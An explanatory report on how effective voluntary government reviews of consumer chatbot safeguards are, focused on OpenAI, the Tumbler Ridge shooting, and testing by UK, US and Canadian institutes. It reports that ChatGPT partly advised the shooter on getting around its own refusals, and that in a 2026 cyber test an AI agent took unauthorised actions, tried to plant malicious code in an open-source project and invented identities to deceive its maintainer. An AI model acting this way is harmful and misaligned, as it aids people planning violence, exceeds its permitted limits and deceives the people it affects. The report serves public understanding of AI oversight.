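# How effective are voluntary government reviews of consumer chatbot safeguards?

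## What is a voluntary government review of a chatbot's safeguards?

In a voluntary government review of a chatbot's safeguards, a public body examines the safeguards, and the company may decline, limit or leave the review without breaking a law. A safeguard here means any measure that keeps a chatbot from causing or assisting harm, whether it is part of training the underlying model or a company's decision to call the police about a user. For example, Karadeglija reported in *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) that Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, announced in April 2026 that a government research institute had gained access to all the "protocols" of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned a user who later committed a mass shooting, but had not alerted police.

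"Voluntary" describes only the legal position. A company may still have strong reasons to agree to a review. OpenAI did, because Canadian ministers had told it in February that they would legislate if it did not quickly strengthen its safety protocols, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026). A background threat is the prospect of a law, a penalty or a lawsuit that gives a company a reason to cooperate. It can persuade a company to take part, but it does not give the reviewer a right to any particular document.

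### The layers of safeguards

OpenAI described most of ChatGPT's safeguards in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Other companies have similar safeguards but differ in how many they use and how strictly they apply them. When a conversation drifts towards violence, the safeguards apply in roughly the following order.

A chatbot's first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers reward the model for declining certain kinds of request, so it learns to refuse them. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to answer historical or educational questions without operational detail. The two kinds of request are hard to separate because a student and an imitator may ask the same question about a past attack. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that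 ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and would not reconstruct them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking.

Users sometimes find wording that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Companies therefore add classifiers, separate programs that score text by how likely it is to belong to a category such as threats or weapons instructions. A classifier can check the user's message before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it, and the company can block text that scores too high. OpenAI also flags accounts for later attention using classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files.

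The chatbot's answers also depend on how old the company thinks the user is. OpenAI's age prediction system uses signals such as behaviour to estimate whether someone is under 18, and moves likely minors to a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults mistaken for minors can confirm their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Constantin wrote that OpenAI is withdrawing practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, even when the question looks harmless.

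If a user seems distressed, the chatbot shows local helplines, encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert. Under the October changes, ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if the user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

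Automated systems monitor whole accounts as well as single messages, because a message that looks harmless on its own can be part of a worrying pattern across weeks of conversations. When the systems flag something, trained staff read it in context and decide whether to dismiss it, treat it as a violation or escalate it. If a violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user's account. It may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal.

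In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is its referral threshold. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because a user planning an attack may never state the target, means and timing in a chat. The company made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026.

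Only some of these safeguards are part of the model, so a reviewer who tests the model alone will miss most of them. Refusals and helpline suggestions come from training and largely remain wherever a company deploys the model. Classifiers, age prediction, parental alerts and account monitoring are software that the company builds around the model for a particular product, so a business that uses the same model through a developer interface may get none of the age checks. Staff apply company rules to make the final decisions on flagged accounts, appeals and police referrals.

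### The government institutes

Three government institutes matter most for this subject, and none of them is a regulator.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Fourth progress report*. It tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation, and it has no legal power to make companies share them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

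The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, is a research unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the agreements and test reports use the name US CAISI. Leading companies work with it "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

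The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government created in November 2024 with $50 million over five years, is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, according to the department's *Question Period Note*. It funds outside research and runs its own projects, including joint testing with institutes abroad. Its website also uses the abbreviation CAISI, so it is safest to write "US CAISI" for the American body and to spell out the Canadian one's name.

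Their remits do not fit consumer chatbots especially well. NIST directs US CAISI towards demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Those examples do not include how ChatGPT treats a suicidal teenager, or what OpenAI's staff do about a user who describes shooting people. UK AISI comes closer, because it has tested safeguards in their own right since its first technical exercise in April 2024. But according to techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, it intended its early tests to warn of potential harm, not to certify safety.

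### Why a product in use differs from a model before release

The institutes do much of their work before the public can use a model. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) that US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with protections reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to measure the worst the model could do, such as how much it would help someone trying to make a chemical weapon. These tests don't cover bans or police referrals, which apply only once there are accounts and users. The agreements also allow assessment after release, which is a different kind of work.

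One difference is the users, who lie about their age, talk for months and come back under new accounts after a ban. Nearly all of them are harmless, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous, and that a classifier flags 99 percent of the dangerous users and 0.1 percent of the rest. It will flag 990 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. A laboratory test could measure both error rates accurately without showing the reviewer whether staff can find the 990. That depends on how many staff check the flags, how much time they have for each case and what instructions they follow.

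A live product also keeps changing. OpenAI introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025 and had made its referral criteria more flexible by February 2026. It reported better recognition of warning signs in long conversations in April, extended its alerts to parents in July and announced the new limits on weapons and past attacks in October. Developers can freeze a model for testing, but the public version of ChatGPT continues to change, so a review finished in the spring would have been partly out of date by the autumn.

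A chatbot's safeguards also include decisions made by staff. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to the person who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but judged that it did not meet the threshold for telling police. In a letter to Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that under the revised criteria the company would refer the same account today. Questioning the model would not have exposed the problem, because the software had flagged the account and staff had decided not to tell police. To find the problem in advance, a reviewer would have needed the written threshold and a sample of past decisions, including cases that staff reviewed but did not refer to police.

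### How it differs from other kinds of scrutiny

In a statutory investigation, a regulator uses powers granted by law, which may include demanding information, ordering changes or imposing penalties. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who can compel testimony and records, announced the findings of a joint investigation of ChatGPT in May 2026. The investigators concluded that the way OpenAI had initially trained the chatbot did not respect Canadian privacy laws. OpenAI could dispute that finding, but it could not have declined the investigation. However, the law also limits what a regulator can investigate. Privacy law covers how a company collects, uses and discloses personal information, and whether a chatbot responds well to a violent user is largely a separate matter. A voluntary review can cover anything the company agrees to discuss.

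Company self-assessment has no outside examiner. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, for example, OpenAI explains its own protections, from training to release, and chooses what to include. Such accounts can be detailed and true, and reviewers usually have to start from them, but they are hard to compare. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government gave this as one reason for founding the institute, arguing that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency.

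In an independent audit, an outside organisation, usually a private one, checks a company's claims against evidence or agreed criteria. Some audits are compulsory. In a voluntary audit, the company invites the auditor and can shape the terms. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR described the pilot as much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A government reviewer without statutory power can also get less access than it was promised. However, it has advantages over a private assessor, including access to classified knowledge about weapons and a minister who can propose a law.

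### Six steps for judging a review

People who call a review a success may mean very different things by it. It helps to separate six outcomes:

1. Access: the company lets reviewers see the systems, records and staff that bear on the question.
2. Findings: the reviewers identify particular weaknesses, or establish that a safeguard works.
3. Changes: the company alters its software, rules or practice in response.
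4. Checks that the changes work: someone other than the team that made a change tests the result.
5. Publication: people outside the company and the government can read what the reviewers found and what the company did about it.
6. Fewer harms: fewer people come to harm than would have done without the review.

The steps do not always happen in this order. A company may fix a weakness as soon as it hears that reviewers are coming, and a government can publish a report that changes nothing. But the later steps are generally harder to reach, and success at the early ones does not guarantee them.

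Suppose a government team gets full access to a chatbot's age prediction system and finds that it treats one in five 15-year-olds as adults. The company retrains the system and informs the minister. So far the review has gone well. But nobody outside the company repeats the measurement on the new version, which may misjudge other users instead, such as 14-year-olds or people who write in French. A month later, an update to the chatbot changes the signals the prediction depends on. The minister's office publishes one paragraph saying that the company has strengthened its protections. By then, teenagers may be getting dangerous answers as often as they did before the review.

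An outsider would have little chance of noticing. When OpenAI announced its changes in October 2026, it did not disclose how many users its age prediction puts in the wrong age group, how many accounts it had banned, or a breakdown of the 200 or more police referrals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Even with those numbers, the sixth step would be hard to establish for the gravest harms. Mass shootings are rare and have many causes, so a year without one after a review could easily be luck.

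## What did Canada's review of OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting achieve?

No publicly known change can be traced to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's review of OpenAI. OpenAI promised Canadian ministers several changes within two weeks of the press revealing that it had banned the shooter, but this was before the review began. Ten months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the institute appears to have published nothing about OpenAI's safeguards.

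### The banned account and the shooting

OpenAI banned the future shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after flagging it for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, but O'Leary later said staff had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the conversations.

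The Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI safety staff wanted the company to alert police, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. In September 2026, lawyers for the victims alleged that OpenAI's investigators had found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that political and public relations concerns did not affect it. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported both accounts.

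A reviewer would need to know which account is right, because the two accounts point to different weaknesses. If staff applied the threshold honestly and the case didn't meet it, the threshold was too narrow and OpenAI could fix the problem by rewriting it. If investigators wanted to call the police and someone overruled them, new wording would do little, and the reviewer should ask who has the final say. To find out which happened, the reviewer would need the case file from June 2025 and interviews with the people who handled it, as well as the written rules.

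After the ban, the shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public, as O'Leary wrote.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old shooter killed two family members at home, then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, before dying by suicide. Around two dozen other people were injured. A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. The public learned of the ban from the Wall Street Journal on 20 February.

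### What OpenAI promised

The four federal ministers responsible for AI, public safety, justice and culture met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa on 24 February. They did not discuss the details of the shooting, because police were still investigating it, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*. The ministers said afterwards they were disappointed not to have heard any "concrete actions".

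O'Leary sent Solomon a letter of commitments two days later. Solomon welcomed the commitments but said they lacked a detailed plan for carrying them out (Global News, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to meet AI minister, B.C. premier over safety changes*, 2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the commitments "cold comfort for the people in Tumbler Ridge" and asked for a national standard on when AI companies must contact police. Solomon also planned to question other AI companies operating in Canada (Osman, *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols*, 2026).

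On 4 March Solomon held a video call with Sam Altman and then announced what the chief executive had agreed to. Ernst, in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, quoted the minister's statement at length. The company's list and the minister's list overlap, but each contains things that the other leaves out:

| Subject | OpenAI's letter, 26 February (O'Leary) | Solomon's statement, 4 March (Ernst) |
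|---|---|---|
| Police referrals | Keep strengthening the criteria, with the Canadian government and experts | Assess how to include Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts in reviewing high-risk cases |
| Contact with police | Direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement | A direct point of contact with the RCMP |
| Users in distress | Point them to helplines and support in their own country or region | Direct them to appropriate local services |
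| Banned users who return | Improve detection and give priority to the highest-risk offenders | Provide a full report on the new systems for identifying them |
| Automated flagging | Periodically assess the thresholds for detecting possible violence | Not mentioned |
| Old cases | Not mentioned | Review previously flagged cases under the new standards and report any missed ones to the RCMP |
| Outside examination | Not mentioned | Solomon will ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model |

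BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* pointed out that the commitments from the call closely mirrored those in the letter. The most important addition was the review of old cases. O'Leary had written that OpenAI began refining its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago", but did not say when the revised criteria took effect. If they took effect before 10 February, OpenAI already had a rule that would have sent the shooter's account to police, but had not applied it to people it had banned earlier. Those people might have included other dangerous users.

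The promise to review old cases also has the weakest confirmation. Solomon said Altman had told him the review was under way, but when BetaKit asked OpenAI about the call, a spokesperson described other steps and did not specifically confirm the review. In April Solomon told senators that the company had to "relook at their past year and reassess their flags", but he did not say how many cases the company had found or passed to the RCMP.

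Eby sought separate commitments from Altman. He wanted an apology, a request Solomon supported, according to the Canadian Press report carried by CKOM. DW reported that Altman later apologised to the community, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Bélisle-Pipon (2026), who criticised Canada's response to the shooting, also listed an agreement to work with British Columbia on regulation.

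### How much the institute got to see

Solomon's statement of 4 March did not list the institute's review among the actions Altman had agreed to. The minister said he would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's "model" and give his office technical advice. BetaKit, however, understood that the institute would examine the report OpenAI had promised on its detection systems. By April, Solomon was talking about the company's "protocols".

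Testing the model would show how ChatGPT responds to someone who describes violence, and reading OpenAI's report would show how the company says it catches banned users, but neither would explain why nobody called the police in June 2025.

The institute usually funds research and runs joint tests, so examining how a company's staff handle dangerous users was also unusual work for it. Its own office leads policy coordination and international engagement, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, and the National Research Council, a federal agency, does some of its research.

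Solomon announced on 10 April that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised, according to Karadeglija.

Four days later he told senators that the institute was engaged with OpenAI "to look closely at their systems" and would report back to him so that the government could decide what kind of regulation was appropriate (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He now counted the institute's access among five requests he had made to the company. He said OpenAI would have to "open up the door", which suggested that some of the access was still to come.

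The terms were still unsettled on 30 April. Solomon told reporters that the institute was working on "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", according to Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026). He indicated that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. Asked how far they had got, he said they were "probably a little beyond negotiating the info". He also said "we don't understand what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold", referring to how OpenAI decides when to act on a user.

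Both statements could be partly true. OpenAI may have handed over its written policies by 10 April while still negotiating over its detection software. It may also have agreed to full access in principle and then bargained over the details. But if the institute had read all the protocols, it is hard to see why the referral threshold was still opaque to the minister 20 days later. His first statement was at least premature, and anyone who read only the 10 April coverage would have thought the access problem was solved.

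Solomon also made regulation wait for the review. "Hard cases make bad laws," he said on 30 April, adding that the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate". There is a sensible argument for waiting, because a law written without knowing how referrals work could flood the police with reports about harmless users. But waiting also gave OpenAI some influence over the timetable, because longer negotiations over access gave the government a reason to delay. Ministers had used the threat of a law to get cooperation in February, but by the end of April they were waiting for the results of that cooperation before deciding on a law. The government was still preparing bills on privacy and online harms, though it had not decided whether the online harms bill would cover chatbots.

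It is unclear whether the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute finished its report on OpenAI. A July 2026 copy of the institute's website lists no such report. A limited search on 6 December 2026 found no public report, and no announcement that the institute had completed one or delivered it to the minister. The institute may have given its advice in private. Solomon had asked for advice to his own office, and his March statement did not promise to make it public.

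### The conversations British Columbia could not get

OpenAI's clearest refusal in the case was over the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The government of British Columbia asked for them and the company said no, according to the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma. "We should all be asking them why," she said on 21 September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In a brief reply to the broadcaster CTV News, OpenAI said it remained committed to working with governments and police but did not explain the refusal.

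O'Leary wrote that OpenAI did give the shooter's second account to law enforcement as soon as it found it. But police were investigating a crime, while the province and the federal ministers wanted to judge the company's conduct. In March, BetaKit reported that OpenAI had not shared the contents of the conversations with the Canadian government either. When Solomon described the institute's work in April, he mentioned systems, protocols and algorithms but did not say whether it would see the conversations. Without them, the institute could read the referral threshold but could not judge for itself whether the shooter's account had met it.

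On the day Sharma disclosed the refusal, she announced that the province had sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that OpenAI was negligent and that its leaders rejected its review team's recommendation to tell the RCMP. It also argues that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". No court had tested these claims when the province filed them.

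A lawsuit can force a company to disclose records, but only if the case gets far enough. OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and their families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia. It argued in part that evidence would be easier to compel there because many of the witnesses and records are in the province. Sharma responded that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the shooter.

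The public learned what was in the shooter's ChatGPT conversations without having to wait for the court. On 24 September the American magazine Mother Jones published an article about both of the shooter's accounts by Mark Follman, its national affairs editor, who had reviewed "significant portions" of the conversations. They included talk of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing and a wish for notoriety. ChatGPT sometimes refused to answer, but the shooter got around its refusals, partly with advice from the chatbot.

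Ministers had spent the spring discussing a different weakness, OpenAI's decision not to call the police. Most of the company's promises dealt with referrals, detection and support services, and none specifically covered how easily a user could talk the model out of a refusal. Solomon's original plan to have the institute examine the model might have exposed this problem, but it would have missed the decision by staff, so the case needed an examination of both.

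Follman also asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and, if so, what staff had done about it. He told Vennavally-Rao that the company declined to answer any of his questions. OpenAI has said it did not know about the second account until after the shooting, but its systems could still have flagged the account without anyone connecting it to the earlier ban. An institute with real access to the company's records could have checked this.

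### How the case scores on the six steps

The review was at most a partial success on access. OpenAI entered talks with the institute and may have shown it a good deal, but the minister gave inconsistent accounts of what the institute had access to, and nobody has published the terms. OpenAI's lack of a Canadian office at the time of the shooting may also have made access harder. Canada's privacy commissioner has said that foreign technology companies are difficult to investigate when they have no office in the country, according to Global News.

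The review has produced no public findings. Outsiders know about the weaknesses from OpenAI's own admissions, from journalists and from people suing the company. OpenAI itself disclosed two of the most serious failures. It confirmed the ban without a referral after the attack, when the press was reporting it, and described the second account in its letter to Solomon.

The changes are harder to attribute to the review, because they have several possible causes. By OpenAI's account, the most important one came before the government got involved, since O'Leary dated the work on the referral criteria to several months before her letter. Critics give more credit to pressure. Senator Katherine Hay said that the company agreed to change its referral thresholds "only after sustained pressure", according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2026). Both accounts may be partly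 right, as O'Leary described changes OpenAI had already made and promised more after meeting the ministers.

The direct contact with Canadian police is the easiest commitment to trace to the ministers. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set it up "per the request of the Ministers". Solomon later told senators that the company's system had reported to the FBI, so a direct line could save time in an emergency. Ministers also deserve credit for the promise to recheck old cases, if OpenAI kept it. They obtained both commitments by summoning the company and threatening to legislate, before the institute had examined anything.

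Lawsuits and press coverage may have prompted OpenAI's October 2026 limits on what ChatGPT will say about past attacks. The limits came within weeks of the province's lawsuit, 30 new complaints from people who were at the school, and the Mother Jones article, and they dealt with the kind of conversation that Follman had described. The institute could have recommended something similar in private, but there is no public evidence that it did. The timing fits the lawsuits and press coverage better, though timing alone is weak evidence.

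The commitments did not require anyone outside OpenAI to check that the changes worked. O'Leary promised that the company would periodically assess its own detection thresholds, and OpenAI would also write the report on its new systems. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining such systems are those who make money from them. The institute could have done an outside check, for example by taking a sample of old cases and comparing its own referral decisions with the company's. If it ran any such check, it has not published the results.

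The government has published nothing from the review so far, although the wider episode did give the public useful information. Canadians could read what the minister said OpenAI had promised and what the company said it had changed. The privacy commissioners published findings about ChatGPT, but these dealt with a different question.

Nobody can say whether the changes have prevented any harm. OpenAI's count of police referrals does not show how many of the referred users were dangerous or how many lived in Canada. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting thresholds could harm privacy, and compared them to asking Google to monitor people's emails and report them. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, rejected the comparison because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. To weigh public safety against privacy, the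 government would need to know how often a referral led police to someone who was planning violence and how often it led them to someone who was not.

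## How much will companies show a reviewer who has no legal powers?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbots, have shown British and American government testers a lot about their models and the filters around them. In their accounts of that work, neither company mentions any record of how staff decided to ban a user or call the police. A reviewer can examine a chatbot at eight levels of access, and can answer questions at each level that can't be answered at the others.

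### What each level of access shows

Any government can open an account and use the public product without the company's help. A tester posing as a worried 15-year-old sees what a real one would, including the helplines and age checks. It helps if the company doesn't know about the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, points out that special treatment for testers would undermine a test of bans or account monitoring. But the tester sees only the final answer. If ChatGPT won't discuss an attack, the model may have refused or a classifier may have blocked the reply, and an outsider can't tell which, or whether anyone at OpenAI noticed.

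A reviewer's software can send the model thousands of messages through the developer interface and measure how often the answers are bad. That rate may not hold for ChatGPT, though, because the interface can lack some of the product's safeguards.

When a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a reviewer needs to test a version without safeguards to find out whether it is able to. Comparing the two versions also shows how much the safeguards achieve. Access to the version without safeguards matters less when reviewing how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager, who will be using the version that has them.

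A reviewer with access to safeguard prototypes and monitoring models can test each filter separately, seeing which one missed a message and how close the score came to the cut-off. The company can still change a prototype easily before launch. This access doesn't show the reviewer what staff do once the software has flagged someone.

Internal policies include the rules for bans and the referral threshold. A reviewer needs them even to interpret the tests above, because a troubling answer may be a failure of the safeguards or something the company decided to allow. The reviewer can also use them to see whether a rule is too narrow, but not whether anyone follows it.

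Staff interviews can reveal who has the final say, how many cases each person handles and which rules people ignore. Staff may be guarded if their employer's lawyer is in the room. They may also disagree, as OpenAI and the victims' lawyers do about who decided the Tumbler Ridge case. Interviews are most useful for learning which records to ask for.

Records of enforcement decisions contain the original flag, staff notes, any messages escalating the case and the outcome, so a reviewer can compare the rules with what happened. Suppose a reviewer picks 300 accounts at random from those that staff banned without telling police, and finds none that met the threshold for a police report. The reviewer can then be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all such accounts met it. If there were 10,000 of these accounts, staff could still have missed up to 100 cases. The reviewer must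 draw the sample, because a company could leave out accounts it should have reported.

User conversations let the reviewer judge a case independently, since staff notes may omit the detail that made a threat credible. They are also the only place to look for dangerous users whom the software never flagged. A random sample would probably miss them. If a classifier has missed 10 dangerous people among 100 million users, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users has about one chance in a thousand of including any of them. It would be better to start with people who later hurt someone and read back through their chats.

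### What the agreements provide

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under these memorandums of understanding, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute would also work with the companies to evaluate and reduce risks, and planned to give them feedback jointly with its British counterpart.

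By May 2026 the parties had renegotiated both agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but the government did not list the changes. On 5 May US CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said US CAISI's agreements covered evaluation before and after release and testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across government could take part.

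These details come from announcements, and the texts of the American agreements do not appear to be public. Brundage and colleagues found that companies almost always negotiate the terms of outside evaluations individually and keep them confidential. Nobody outside can check whether a company promised a fixed testing period, or whether it can withhold a model without giving a reason. The agreements also depend on US CAISI, an institution that could change quickly. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) noted that it still lacked permanent legal standing.

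In August 2026 the White House met technology leaders to finalise a further security review for "closed" models, which their developers control tightly. It was unclear whether the government would ever release the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

Britain has published more, though the text commits the company to little. In the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, signed in July 2025, the two sides agree to work together to understand and reduce security risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and OpenAI described its contents as "non-binding commitments to explore". The passage on technical information does not specify which models or documents OpenAI will share, or whether access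 continues after release. In practice, UK AISI has tested safeguards both before and after launch. The public descriptions of the American and British agreements do not mention bans, police referrals or users' records.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they provided in 2025

Both companies described their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). What they reported giving goes well beyond the wording of the British memorandum:

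| Access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Products and models in use | US CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer, after its release | Testers looked for weaknesses before and after release |
| Safeguards-off models | UK AISI received versions with certain protections removed | Both institutes received versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
| Prototypes and monitoring | UK AISI received unreleased safeguards and the written reasoning of internal monitoring models | Both received early classifiers and could see the scores directly |
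| Internal policies | Guidance on biological misuse | Detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests |
| Contact with staff | Roughly weekly meetings with UK AISI, including technical teams | Daily channels of communication at critical times |
| Enforcement records | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| User conversations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The gap in the last two rows does not prove that the companies refused to share records about users. The institutes may never have asked for them, since their work concerned biological weapons, attempts to get around classifiers and attacks on ChatGPT Agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

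One of OpenAI's concessions was to switch off its system for banning accounts so that UK AISI could keep attacking without interruption. This helped the testers find weaknesses, but it also meant they could not see whether the system would ban them. UK AISI judged from the number of automated flags that OpenAI's monitoring would probably detect a real attacker and lead to a ban. That inference is reasonable for the software, but the exercise did not test how staff would respond to a real user.

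Companies also gave reviewers very different amounts of time. OpenAI's work with UK AISI ran from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). In that time, a team can run its existing tests but has little chance to design new ones or investigate an odd result.

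### How much access is enough?

Researchers were debating how much access auditors need before the institutes had done much testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) objected to audits limited to black-box access, in which the auditor can only send a system inputs and observe its outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a company that knows the tests can fix the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper recommended adding white-box access, which lets auditors examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, data, deployment details and the company's own test results.

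Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access more mildly, as the necessary minimum, because it tests the real system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since a necessary minimum may not be enough. For consumer safeguards, outside-the-box access is the more useful addition, because it lets reviewers see the company's documents.

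By 2026 the proposals had become more specific. Charnock and colleagues defined three levels, with each higher level giving reviewers deeper access to the model and more information about it. They treated the time allowed separately, with a range from none before release to more than 20 working days. They were writing about dangerous capabilities, so the levels have little to do with how a company treats its users.

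Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of a whole company, with self-harm and emotional dependence among the risks to check. At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks, relies heavily on what the company tells it and cannot detect gaps between written policy and practice. The researchers estimated, very roughly, that this would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and can find such gaps in the areas they examine, for $1 million or more. The two highest levels, meant to catch deliberate deception, were not yet feasible.

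By those descriptions, a review of OpenAI's referral decisions would need at least the second level. In the deepest outside assessments the paper's authors knew of, including those by the British and American institutes, they had heard of only one staff interview. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and would gain if companies bought more audits.

### The companies' case for limits

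Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues listed the main ones: attackers could learn from a leak how to bypass a classifier, evaluators can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and people who test for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time that the company needs elsewhere.

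A testing accident in 2026 gave the security argument a concrete example. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, while running cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls had contributed, paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its containment.

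The accident is a reason to control how testers run powerful models with the protections off, but it is irrelevant to whether a reviewer may read a company's policy on calling the police. Companies can also manage many of the other risks by giving evaluators temporary accounts, letting them read documents only in a supervised room, or appointing one employee to handle requests. Charnock and colleagues pointed out that other industries already do these things.

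### Why records about consumer harm are harder to get

Incentives probably explain part of the difference. A government tester who defeats a biological safeguard gives the company free expertise on a problem it wants to solve. A reviewer who reads referral files may find that the company made a mistake before somebody died. SecureWorld also argued that companies that join the American tests help define what "safe AI" means and gain commercially from it. Opening enforcement files to a government offers no comparable reward. But companies can also point to real obstacles: privacy, trade secrets, lawsuits and foreign jurisdiction.

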